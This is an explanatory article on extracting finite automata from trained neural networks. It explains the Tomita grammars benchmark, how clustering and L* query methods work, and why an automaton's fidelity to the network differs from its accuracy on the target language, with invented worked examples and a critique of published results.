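# Benchmarks and fidelity measures for extracting finite automata from neural networks

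## What is automaton extraction, and what is compared with what?

Automaton extraction is a group of machine learning techniques that take a neural network trained on sequences and return a finite-state machine, a simple device with a fixed number of internal states, that is meant to behave as the network does. A trained network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and it is very hard to read a rule off them, whereas a person can follow a small finite-state machine by hand. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives two motives for extraction. Some researchers want to know how a network organizes a language internally, and others want a symbolic substitute for the network to use in model checking, the automatic verification of a system against a specification.

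An extracted automaton is useful only if it is faithful to what it is meant to represent. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are small languages whose correct automaton they already know, and with measures of agreement. Both rely on a few definitions from formal language theory.

### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. With the alphabet {0, 1}, the sequence 0110 is a string, and so is the empty string, which has no symbols at all. A language, in the technical sense, is any set of strings. Take the set of all strings of 0s and 1s in which 000 never appears as a block. The string 1001 belongs to it and 10001 does not. The language is infinite, since 1, 11, 111 and so on all belong, but its description is short. (It is also the fourth of the Tomita grammars, the seven small languages that serve as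 the field's standard test.)

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine that sorts strings into accepted and rejected. It consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The machine reads a string from left to right, one symbol at a time, and moves from state to state as the rule dictates. If it stands in an accepting state after the last symbol, it accepts the string; otherwise it rejects it. Four states are enough for the language without 000:

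| State | What the state records | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no 0 at the end so far | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 at the end | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s at the end | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | no |

On the string 010011, the machine starts in A and passes through B, A, B, C, A and A. A is an accepting state, so the machine accepts the string. On 10001, it passes through A, B, C, D and D, and rejects the string. No symbol leads out of D, so the machine rejects every string that contains 000.

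A regular language is a set of strings for which some DFA accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. Many languages are not regular. The usual example is the set of balanced strings of parentheses, because recognizing it requires counting open parentheses without an upper limit, which a machine with a finite number of states cannot do.

Many different DFAs can accept the same regular language. Erickson (2025), in *Finite-State Machines*, shows this with the strings that contain 11. A straightforward program stores whether 11 has appeared yet (two possibilities) and the last two symbols read (seven possibilities, including the cases where fewer than two have been read), which makes a DFA with 14 states. Erickson then removes information the DFA does not need to store, which gives an equivalent DFA with six states and finally one with three.

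Every regular language has a minimal DFA, the one with the fewest states, which is unique up to the names of the states. Its uniqueness follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which says that two strings can lead to the same state exactly when, for every continuation, adding it to both strings gives results that are either both in the language or both outside it. In the language of strings without 000, the strings 1 and 01 can share a state because any continuation has the same outcome after either one. The strings 0 and 00 need different states because adding a 0 to each gives 00, which is in the language, and 000, which is not.

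*DFA minimization*, from the University of Illinois, states that if this test divides all strings into k groups, the minimal DFA, meaning the smallest one that accepts the language, has k states. For the machine above, the empty string, 0, 00 and 000 belong to four different groups, so no three-state machine accepts the same language. The string 000 is outside the language, while the other three are in it. Appending 0 separates 00 from both 0 and the empty string, and appending 00 separates 0 from the empty string. The theorem also implies that two DFAs accept the same language exactly when their minimal forms match apart from the state names. This is a practical test because minimal forms can be computed efficiently.

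### From a trained network to an automaton

Most extraction work starts from a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a hidden state, which is a list of real numbers, often 50 or 100 of them or more. At each step, a function with learned weights computes a new hidden state from the current one and the next symbol. For an accept/reject task, a second function, the classifier, maps the last hidden state to accept or reject. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call the RNN and classifier together an RNN-acceptor. Weiss (2021), in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, matches its parts with those of a DFA: hidden states with automaton states, the initial hidden state with the start state, and the classifier with the marking of states as accepting or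 rejecting. But a hidden state is a point in a continuous space, so an RNN may have infinitely many of them.

The network is trained on a finite set of strings, each labelled as inside or outside some language, until its outputs fit the labels. The trained network classifies any string, including strings much longer than any in the training data, so it defines a language of its own. That language may be the intended one or only resemble it, and it is not guaranteed to be regular.

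Hidden-state clustering is one family of extraction methods. The researcher runs the network on many strings, records the hidden state, a list of numbers, after every symbol, and groups similar hidden states together. Each group becomes a state of the automaton, and the transitions follow the moves the network makes between groups on each symbol. If members of one group move to different groups on the same symbol, a common remedy is to keep the most frequent move. Standard minimisation then merges redundant states. The method assumes that the hidden states of a well-trained network gather in clusters that correspond to the states of the minimal DFA, an assumption that *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) traces through most of the early work. The result also depends on the number of groups. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction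 for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use k-means, a clustering procedure that needs this number in advance, and repeat the extraction with every number from 3 to 15. Too few groups will combine strings that need different states under the Myhill-Nerode theorem. An older technique, which divides the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals, can create too many groups. With only two intervals each, 50 numbers make 2^50 cells, more than a thousand trillion.

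The other family, query learning, is based on L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly. Membership queries alone can't identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain. In extraction, the trained network serves as the teacher. It answers a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no practical procedure is known for comparing a network with a DFA on all strings. One substitute is to test random strings until the two disagree. Weiss and colleagues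 instead compare the proposed DFA with a second, rough automaton made by partitioning the network's hidden states. When the two automata disagree on a string, the network's classification of it shows whether the string is a counterexample to the proposed DFA or the partition needs refining. This form of query learning therefore also uses the network's internals, but only to find useful strings.

A run of L* on the language of strings that don't contain 000 shows how the algorithm adds states. This run assumes a perfect teacher and uses the version of the algorithm taught in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. The first proposal has a single accepting state, so it accepts everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 000. The algorithm checks where the proposal goes wrong along this string and finds that adding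 00 after 0 gives a rejected string, while adding it after the empty string gives an accepted one. It therefore gives 0 its own state. The second proposal has two accepting states, so it still accepts everything, and the teacher returns the same counterexample. The algorithm then finds that adding 0 after 00 gives a rejected string, while adding it after 0 gives an accepted one, so 00 becomes the third state. Further membership queries show that 000 fits none of these three states, and it becomes the fourth. The third proposal is the four-state machine in the table above, and the teacher confirms it.

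Both families can in principle be applied to networks that are not recurrent. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) nevertheless applies the method of Weiss and colleagues to small transformers by treating the list of numbers just before the output layer as the state.

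### Three objects and three comparisons

An extraction experiment on a known language involves three things that can each classify a string: the target language, whose examples the network was trained on; the trained network; and the extracted automaton, the DFA that the method returns. Researchers can compare them in three ways.

Network accuracy is the share of test strings on which the network gives the target language's answer. It measures how well training went and involves no extraction. Fidelity is the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network agree. The automaton's accuracy is the share on which it gives the target language's answer. Exact recovery is stricter and holds only if the automaton accepts precisely the target language. When researchers repeat an extraction many times, the success rate is the share of runs that they count as exact recovery. Marzouk asks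 whether the automaton is equivalent to the target's, while Wang and colleagues compute the rate from the automata that score 100% on the test strings.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Weiss and colleagues largely use "accuracy" for an extracted DFA's agreement with the network (its fidelity), while Wang and colleagues use it for agreement with the target's labels. An accuracy of 99% can therefore measure different things in different papers.

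The target and the automaton are both finite machines, so a computer can decide exactly whether they accept the same language, using the minimisation test described above. Comparisons that involve the network have no such exact test in practice, so researchers estimate agreement from a finite set of strings, which brings the usual problems of sampling.

If the automaton differs from the target, the fault can lie in two places, as Adriaensen and Maene point out. Either the network did not learn the target language, or the extraction did not capture the network. An invented example has some of both. Let the target be the language without 000, and let the extraction return a five-state DFA that accepts every string without 0000, so that it tolerates one zero too many. The network, also invented, gives the verdicts in the third column:

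| String | Target | Network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| 00 | accept | accept | accept |
| 0101 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1001 | accept | accept | accept |
| 110100 | accept | accept | accept |
| 000 | reject | reject | accept |
| 10001 | reject | accept | accept |
| 110001 | reject | accept | accept |
| 0000 | reject | reject | reject |
| 100001 | reject | reject | reject |

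The network differs from the target on 10001 and 110001, so network accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The automaton differs from the network only on 000, so fidelity is 90%. The automaton differs from the target on all three strings, so its accuracy is 70%. Exact recovery fails, and the string 000 alone is enough to show this.

The three numbers are not independent. Each string has only two possible verdicts, so the target, the network and the automaton either all agree on it or one differs from the other two. A string therefore counts as a disagreement in none of the three comparisons or in exactly two. So, on one shared set of test strings, the automaton's error rate against the target is at most the sum of the network's error rate and the automaton's rate of disagreement with the network, and at least the difference between those two rates. Here the rates are 20% and 10%, so the automaton's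 accuracy must be between 70% and 90%. The automaton in the table has an accuracy of 70%. An automaton that rejected 10001 and matched the network on every other string would have the same 90% fidelity but an accuracy of 90%, one string better than the network. With a fidelity of 100%, the automaton would make the same two mistakes as the network and have the same 80% accuracy.

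## What are the Tomita grammars, and why did they become the standard test?

The language of strings without 000, the example in the previous section, is one of seven that Masaru Tomita used in 1982 to test a program for learning automata. Papers use "Tomita grammars" and "Tomita languages" interchangeably. A grammar is a set of rules that generates a language, but every regular grammar has a DFA for the same language, so the choice of word makes no difference here.

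### Where the grammars come from

Tomita (1982), in *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing*, used a search program rather than a neural network to learn languages from strings labelled as inside or outside each language. The program built an automaton and altered it step by step until it accepted all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A heuristic makes sense here because finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, as Pollack (1991) notes in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, so no known method is fast in every case. According to Watrous and Kuhn, who later used the same languages for neural networks, Tomita's search covered automata with up to eight states and found a recognizer for each language.

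Tomita also chose a small set of example strings for each language. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) reprints between 15 and 24 per language, leaving out the empty string. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, the accepted examples are the strings of one to eight 1s, and the rejected examples are eight strings that contain at least one 0.

Around 1990 several groups began to train recurrent networks on these languages, and many of them chose second-order networks. In a second-order network, each new hidden value depends on products of old hidden values and inputs:

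S_i(t+1) = g( sum over j and k of W_ijk · S_j(t) · I_k(t) )

Here S_j(t) is the j-th hidden value after t symbols. I_k(t) is 1 if the next symbol is the k-th of the alphabet and 0 otherwise. The W_ijk are learned weights, and g maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since only one input is 1 at any step, each symbol has its own table of weights, which the network uses to compute the next hidden state from the current one. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that this resembles the transition rule of a DFA. They also consider learning regular languages a good test bed for recurrent networks because the network has to store information about its state for an indefinite time and doesn't have to extract features from the input first.

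Pollack trained such networks on Tomita's examples in 1991. The next year, C. Lee Giles and colleagues, and then Watrous and Kuhn, published back-to-back articles in *Neural Computation* on training second-order networks to recognize regular languages. Both groups also extracted automata from their networks. Weiss and colleagues credit Giles and his collaborators with extensive work on extraction. Giles also coauthored the 2018 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which uses the same seven grammars.

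Researchers still use Tomita's languages, but his original examples were too few to determine what a network learns. Blair and Pollack trained networks with two hidden values and 17 parameters on Tomita's strings. All seven networks fitted their examples within 800 passes through the data, but a test of regularity suggested that the networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 had learned non-regular languages, even after 10,000 passes. Later researchers made their own, much larger training sets. For instance, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) train each network on 100,000 strings of length 100 in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*.

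### The seven definitions

All the example strings in this table come from Tomita's sets. Every one of the grammars also accepts the empty string.

| Grammar | Which strings it accepts | Accepted | Rejected | States in the minimal DFA | States without the dead state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 1010 | 101 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | no odd block of 0s after an odd block of 1s (two versions exist) | 100100 | 1001000 | 5 | 4 |
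| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 0010 | 0001 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 1001 | 1000 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 10111 | 11001 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 00110011 | 1010 | 5 | 4 |

The table has two columns for the number of states because papers differ on whether to count the dead state, a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of, such as state D in the automaton for strings without 000. Blair and Pollack count it and list 2, 3, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 5 states. Merrill and Tsilivis list 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4, because their definition of a DFA sends missing transitions to an "undefined" state outside the set of states. Grammars 5 and 6 have no dead state, since any string can be extended to an accepted one.

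Wang and colleagues write that the automata have between three and six states. This range fits neither convention, and they draw a two-state machine for grammar 1. They also say that they set the shortest string length in each data set equal to the number of states. The lengths for the first six grammars are 1, 2, 4, 3, 4 and 3, which match the counts without the dead state, but the length for grammar 7 is 1. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses when they compare the size of an extracted automaton with the minimal size. For example, a four-state automaton for grammar 7 is minimal if the dead state is not counted, but one state short if it is.

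The wording of grammar 3 matters more, because the two versions in use define different languages. Wang and colleagues require an even number of consecutive 0s directly after an odd number of consecutive 1s, as do Merrill and Tsilivis, who use the version of Weiss and colleagues. Watrous and Kuhn exclude an odd block of 0s anywhere after an odd block of 1s. The shortest string on which the versions differ is 100110. The first version accepts it because the last 0 comes directly after an even block of 1s, but the second rejects it because that 0 also comes after the single 1 at the start.

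Each version needs five states, and the two automata differ in a single transition, the one from state D on the symbol 1:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1, "followed by" | Next state on 1, "anywhere after" | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | A | B | B | yes |
| B | C | A | A | yes |
| C | D | E | E | no |
| D | C | B | D | yes |
| E (dead) | E | E | E | no |

The machine is in state B when the current block of 1s has odd length so far. It is in state C when an odd number of 0s has followed such a block, and in state D when an even number has. In the "anywhere after" version, the machine also stays in D while it reads later 1s.

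Tomita's examples show which version is the original. His rejected strings include 0111001101 and 11011100110, but the "followed by" version accepts both. Going by their wording, the more recent papers therefore test a different language from Tomita's under the same number.

Grammar 5 also has two wordings, which agree if read correctly. Watrous and Kuhn require the number of 01 pairs plus the number of 10 pairs to be even. When a string of even length is cut into pairs from left to right, 01 and 10 contain one 1 each, while 00 and 11 contain none and two, so the number of 1s is even exactly when the number of mixed pairs is even. The number of 0s is then even too, because the length is even. If strings of odd length are rejected, this is the same language as in the table. Counting every neighbouring 01 and 10, including overlaps, instead gives the language of strings that begin and end with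 the same symbol. That language contains 010, which Tomita lists as rejected, and leaves out 0101, which he lists as accepted.

### How many strings each grammar accepts

The seven grammars differ enormously in how many of the 2^N strings of length N they accept. Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length. Grammar 2 accepts one if N is even and none if N is odd.

Grammar 4 accepts strings that do not contain 000. An accepted string of length 3 or more must end in 1, 10 or 100, and any accepted string can come before that ending. The number of accepted strings of length N is therefore T(N) = T(N−1) + T(N−2) + T(N−3) for N ≥ 3. The sequence starts with 1, 2 and 4 for lengths 0, 1 and 2 and continues 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149. It is a Tribonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the three before it.

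Grammar 5 accepts no strings of odd length, because an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s add up to an even length. At an even length N, the first N−1 symbols can be anything, and exactly one choice of last symbol makes the number of 1s even. The number of 0s is then even as well, so the grammar accepts 2^(N−1) strings, half of all strings of that length.

Grammar 6 accepts a string if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is divisible by 3. Adding either symbol to an accepted string gives a rejected one, and exactly one of the two symbols turns a rejected string into an accepted one. The number of accepted strings of length N+1 therefore equals the number of rejected strings of length N. For lengths 0 to 8, the numbers of accepted strings are 1, 0, 2, 2, 6, 10, 22, 42 and 86. In general, the count is (2^N + 2)/3 for even N and (2^N − 2)/3 for odd N, which is about a third of all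 strings.

A string belongs to the language of grammar 7 exactly when, with an extra 0 in front, its symbol changes at most three times from left to right. For a string of length N, there are N places where a change can occur, so the language contains 1 + N + C(N,2) + C(N,3) strings of that length, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N places.

The counts for grammar 3 come from the transition table above. The number of strings that reach a state after N+1 symbols is the sum, over its incoming transitions, of the number of strings that reach each transition's starting state after N symbols. For the "followed by" version, adding the counts for states A, B and D gives 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 18, 32, 56 and 100 accepted strings at lengths 0 to 8. The "anywhere after" version accepts the same number up to length 5 and one fewer at length 6, because it rejects 100110.

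| Grammar | N = 8 | N = 14 | N = 20 | Share at N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 3, "followed by" | 100 | 3,056 | 93,760 | 8.9% |
| 3, "anywhere after" | 93 | 2,295 | 52,401 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 149 | 5,768 | 223,317 | 21.3% |
| 5 | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 6 | 86 | 5,462 | 349,526 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 93 | 470 | 1,351 | 0.13% |
| All strings | 256 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

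Grammar 7 accepts more strings of length 8 than grammar 6 does, but at length 20, grammar 6 accepts over 250 times as many.

### Two measures of complexity

Wang and colleagues rank the grammars with two measures. The first, which they call entropy, depends on how evenly a grammar divides strings into accepted and rejected. If all strings of length N are put in random order, and a of them are accepted and r rejected, the expected number of neighbouring pairs with different labels is 2ar/2^N. The entropy at length N is the base-2 logarithm of this number, divided by N, and the entropy of the grammar is the limit as N grows. At N = 14, the expected number for grammar 5 is 2 · 8,192 · 8,192 / 16,384 = 8,192, or 2^13, so the entropy is 13/14, about 0.93. For grammar 1, the expected number is just under 2 and the entropy is about 0.07.

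The second measure is the average edit distance. A string's edit distance is the smallest number of symbols one must replace to get a string of the same length with the opposite label. Wang and colleagues average this separately over accepted and rejected strings, then take the mean of the two averages. Under grammar 1, the one accepted string of length N needs a single replacement, while a rejected string needs one for each 0 it contains, about N/2 on average. At N = 14 the result is (1 + 7)/2 = 4. Under grammar 5 at even lengths, replacing any symbol changes both parities, so the distance is always 1. Every string then belongs to a border pair, two strings one edit apart of which only one is in the language, and a network that fails to account for a single symbol gives the wrong answer.

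Both measures lead Wang and colleagues to the same three classes:

| Grammars | Growth in the number of accepted strings | Entropy in the limit | Average edit distance at N = 8 | Average edit distance at N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | at most like a power of N | 0 | 2.51 (1 and 2), 1.17 (7) | 4.00 (1 and 2), 1.75 (7) |
| 3, 4 | exponential, but slower than 2^N | between 0 and 1 | 1.13 (3), 1.16 (4) | 1.30 (3), 1.22 (4) |
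| 5, 6 | a fixed share of 2^N | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Their entropy values for grammar 3 are for the "followed by" version. That version accepts 100 strings at N = 8 and 3,056 at N = 14, which give the published entropies of 0.87 and 0.88. The other version would give 0.86 and 0.85.

The classes describe very long strings, but Wang and colleagues use strings of at most 16 symbols in their experiments. At N = 8, the entropy of grammar 7 is 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 of grammar 6, although the two belong to opposite classes. Wang and colleagues concede that entropy barely separates grammars 3 and 4 from 5 and 6 for strings this short, and find that edit distance separates them better but takes more computation.

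In the limit of long strings, Wang and colleagues give the edit distance as infinite for grammars 1, 2 and 7 and as greater than 1 for grammars 3 and 4, which suggests a finite value for the last two. But the distance for grammar 4 also grows without limit. In a random string of 0s and 1s, 000 first appears after 14 symbols on average. If its last 0 is changed to a 1, the next 000 appears after another 14 symbols on average. A long random string therefore needs about one replacement for every 14 symbols, and almost all long strings are rejected strings. The distance grows more slowly than for grammar 1, which needs about one replacement for every two symbols.

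Neither measure depends on the number of states. The language of strings with an even number of 1s has a two-state DFA, and its entropy and edit distance in the limit are the same as grammar 5's. The language of all-1s strings whose length is divisible by 100 needs 101 states, including the dead state, yet it is in the lowest class with grammar 1. Among the Tomita grammars, grammar 7 has five states and is in the lowest class, while grammar 6 has three and is in the highest.

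This omission shows in the experiments. For most of the network types they tested, Wang and colleagues found that the average accuracy of extracted automata falls as entropy rises. But exact extraction succeeded much more often on grammar 1 than on grammar 2, which has the same entropy, and they suggest that grammar 1's smaller automaton may be the reason. Merrill and Tsilivis say that, informally, the languages get harder to learn as the grammar number increases, which would make grammar 7 the hardest. Grammar 7 was the only one on which their extraction method sometimes missed the exact automaton. The three classes indicate reasonably well how sensitive a language is to single symbols, but they are poor predictors of how much a network has to remember.

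### Why researchers kept using them

Wang and colleagues say the suite is popular partly because the correct automata are known. A researcher can compare an extracted automaton with the true one and see how each choice in the experiment affects the result, whereas for real data a correct DFA may not exist. The automata also have at most five states, so a researcher can draw one on paper and find a wrong transition by eye.

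Small networks can learn the Tomita grammars quickly. Blair and Pollack use networks with 17 parameters, while Wang and colleagues use about 1,220 for five of the grammars, 10,500 for grammar 6 and 30,100 for grammar 5. The networks of Merrill and Tsilivis reached perfect accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data. Experiments can therefore be repeated many times, and Wang and colleagues extract 130 automata for every pair of network type and grammar. The seven languages, though simple, also differ widely in how many strings they accept, from one string of each length to half of all strings.

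The grammars also became standard through habit, since a new method is easiest to judge on languages that earlier methods were tested on. Wang and colleagues say that they adopt the grammars because previous work did, and in 2022 Merrill and Tsilivis called them the standard benchmark for extraction from recurrent networks. But results from different papers are not always directly comparable, because training sets have grown from two dozen strings to 100,000 and grammar 3 is no longer the language that Tomita used. Merrill and Tsilivis also caution that their scores are not directly comparable with those of Weiss and colleagues, whose method can make new queries to the network, while their own method works from a fixed set of strings.

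## Should the automaton match the network or the language it was trained on?

Researchers extract automata for two purposes, which need different measures of success. Some want to recover the rule behind the data. They use the network only to infer a regular language from labelled examples, so extraction succeeds if the automaton accepts the target language. Others want to describe the network, including its mistakes. Weiss and colleagues, for example, look for a DFA that classifies strings just as the network does. TAYSIR, a 2023 extraction competition, also took the network's output as the ground truth.

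Matching the network and matching the target language are the same aim if the network classifies every string correctly, but no automaton can do both if the network errs on even one string.

A hypothetical network for grammar 1, the strings that contain only 1s, shows how much a network and its language can differ. Its hidden state is one number, which starts at 1. Reading a 1 multiplies the number by 0.99, and reading a 0 sets it to 0. The network accepts a string if the number is above 0.5 after the last symbol. After 68 1s the number is about 0.505, and after 69 it is just under 0.5. The network classifies every string of up to 68 symbols correctly but rejects every longer string, including those that contain only 1s.

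Suppose a researcher clusters the hidden states from strings of at most 15 symbols. All the values are either 0 or between 0.86 and 1, so they form two obvious groups, which give the two-state DFA for grammar 1. This DFA matches the rule exactly but disagrees with the network on every string of 69 or more 1s. An automaton faithful to the network would need 70 states, one for each number of 1s from 0 to 68 and a dead state.

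An automaton that is more accurate than its network on a set of strings must disagree with the network on some of them. If its accuracy is ten points higher, its fidelity on those strings is at most 90%.

### Automata that outscore their networks

*An Empirical Evaluation of Recurrent Neural Network Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reported such automata. They trained second-order networks on all seven Tomita grammars, extracted a DFA from each by k-means clustering, and tested the networks and the DFAs on 100,000 strings of length 200. The published version, *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), repeats the comparison with networks trained on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. The table gives its scores at the first and last epochs tested, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The short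 strings are test strings for grammars 3, 4 and 5 and apparently training strings for the others.

| Grammar | Epochs | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Automaton, length 200 | Automaton first scores 1.0 at epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 → 210 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.0044 | 0.0040 → 1.0 | 90 |
| 2 | 100 → 700 | 0.0 → 0.97 | 0.0 → 0.020 | 0.0020 → 1.0 | 300 |
| 3 | 10 → 70 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.091 → 0.86 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 10 |
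| 4 | 10 → 70 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.0033 → 0.0078 | 0.0014 → 1.0 | 40 |
| 5 | 600 → 900 | 0.63 → 1.0 | 0.63 → 1.0 | 0.67 → 1.0 | 800 |
| 6 | 90 → 270 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 210 |
| 7 | 20 → 140 | 0.92 → 1.0 | 0.64 → 1.0 | 0.0020 → 1.0 | 60 |

By the last epoch, every automaton has a perfect score, but the networks for grammars 1 to 4 do not. For grammar 3, the network's score on long strings falls from 1.0 at epoch 50 to 0.86 at epoch 70.

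The caption calls these numbers classification errors, which cannot be right, because Wang and colleagues describe networks with a score of 1.0 as 100% accurate. The numbers do not look like accuracy either. The network for grammar 6 scores 0.0 at three epochs in a row, and a classifier that is wrong on every single string would be very odd. What does fit is the F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

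Here TP is the number of strings correctly accepted, FP the number wrongly accepted and FN the number wrongly rejected. An automaton that accepts everything gets 0.67 on grammar 5, where half of all strings of length 200 belong to the language, and 0.5 on grammar 6, where a third do. The early automata for those grammars got exactly these scores.

If the score is F1, some of the automata's early leads over the networks are not evidence that they match the language better. At epoch 650, the network for grammar 5 scores 0.3 on long strings and the automaton scores 0.67, but the automaton could get that score by accepting every string. On grammar 6, the network would probably rank ahead of the automaton if the score were accuracy instead. A network with an F1 of 0.0 has not correctly accepted any string, most likely because it rejects them all. It would then be 67% accurate, while an automaton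 that accepts every string would be 33% accurate.

F1 also exaggerates some failures. Suppose a test set contains 100 accepted strings among 100,000, and a network gets all 100 right but wrongly accepts 20,000 others. Its accuracy is 80% and its F1 is about 0.01, close to the scores of the grammar 4 network. So the gap between 0.0078 and 1.0 is real, but it does not mean that the grammar 4 network is wrong on almost every string.

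The 2017 preprint reports error counts, from which fidelity can be calculated. After ten epochs on grammar 4, the network made 28,179 errors on the 100,000 long strings and the automaton made none. The two therefore disagreed on exactly the strings the network got wrong, and fidelity was 71.8%. On grammar 3 at the same epoch, the network made 8,451 errors and the automaton made 99,771, which puts fidelity between 8% and 9%.

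In the published version, the order of the two grammars is reversed, and the automaton for grammar 3 is perfect from epoch 10 while the one for grammar 4 is perfect only from epoch 40. The two versions used different training sets, and each entry comes from a single extraction, so the exact epoch at which an automaton becomes more accurate than its network is weak evidence. There is much stronger evidence that a network can be perfect on short strings and poor on long ones while its automaton is right on both.

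### Did the extraction repair the errors or hide them?

Minimisation leaves the accepted language unchanged, so the change must come from clustering and the rule that turns clusters into transitions.

In the invented network above, the hidden number drifts a little with each 1 until it crosses the threshold. Small deviations in a real network can build up in the same way over 200 steps. Clustering removes the invented network's drift, because the automaton returns to exactly the same state after each symbol. Keeping only the most frequent move between clusters removes more of the network's behaviour, and the preprint lists counts of the rarer moves that Wang and colleagues discarded this way. Some of these moves may be noise from poor clustering, but others may be the start of a real error.

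The automaton extracted from the grammar 4 network is built from hidden states on short strings, where the network was right, and extends that behaviour to all lengths. It therefore corrects the network's failures on long strings. This is useful to someone who wants the rule, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it to improve how networks handle long sequences. But it hides those failures, the most important fact about the network, from someone who wants to know what the network does.

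The same difficulty affects Wang and colleagues' reply to Kolen, who argued in 1994 that nearby hidden states can drift far apart, so that partitioning them yields transitions that look random although the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues respond that they got accurate automata from ten random initial states per grammar, provided the number of clusters was large enough. They measured accuracy on short test strings, which their networks classified perfectly, so the automata were also faithful to the networks on those strings. But Kolen's objection concerns what happens as differences grow, so long strings matter more, and on those the automata's accuracy and fidelity differed.

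Wang and colleagues also examined two small networks, with nine hidden values each, whose automata were wrong. On short test strings, the automata were 93% accurate on grammar 3 and 98% accurate on grammar 4. The networks made no errors on these strings, so the automata's fidelity equals their accuracy. As the strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the automata fewer. Wang and colleagues attributed the automata's improvement to the growing share of rejected strings, most of which the faulty automata also reject. For grammar 4, the share of accepted strings falls from 21% at length 20 to about 6 in 100 million at length 200. A machine that rejects everything would also improve as the strings grew, so this result is poor evidence that the automata had learned something the networks had not.

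Some of the "correct" automata also differ from the target. Those for grammars 3, 4 and 7 have 6, 5 and 7 states, while the minimal DFAs have 5, 4 and 5. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra states arise because the data contained no strings shorter than three symbols and the automata fail to recognize such strings. This is not exact recovery under the strict definition, because grammar 4 accepts 1 and 00, but the test strings could not reveal the difference. The automata may still describe the networks faithfully if the networks reject the same short strings, which would be easy to check because there are only seven strings with fewer than three symbols.

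### A network that accepts 25.net

Weiss and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which extraction exposed errors that testing had missed. They trained a network on simple e-mail addresses, such as 0@m.com, over an alphabet of 38 symbols (letters, digits, the @ sign and the full stop). It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. When they applied query learning to it, about half a minute of searching for counterexamples turned up seven strings. The network classified four of them correctly and the proposed DFA did not. The other three were 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, which the network accepts although none contains an @.

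A faithful automaton has to accept 25.net because the network does, even though the string is not a valid e-mail address. A method that returned the correct DFA for e-mail addresses would score 100% on both data sets but hide the network's errors, which a user would want to know about.

Query learning did not produce a good automaton for this network either. After 178 seconds it proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. A DFA for addresses made of letters or digits, an @, more letters or digits, and then .com, .net or .co. plus two letters needs only 13 states, including the dead state. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small DFA. Their k-means extraction, tried with up to 100 clusters, returned an automaton that rejects every string. The query-learning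 run was still informative, because each counterexample is a real string that the network itself classified, regardless of the quality of the final automaton.

Even a method that aims for fidelity to the network can recover the target language instead. Weiss and colleagues report that they extracted the correct grammar from all seven of their Tomita networks, but the network for grammar 6 was 99.94% accurate on held-out strings. It misclassified a few of them, so the correct DFA does not exactly describe that network.

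### Fidelity tests with deliberate errors

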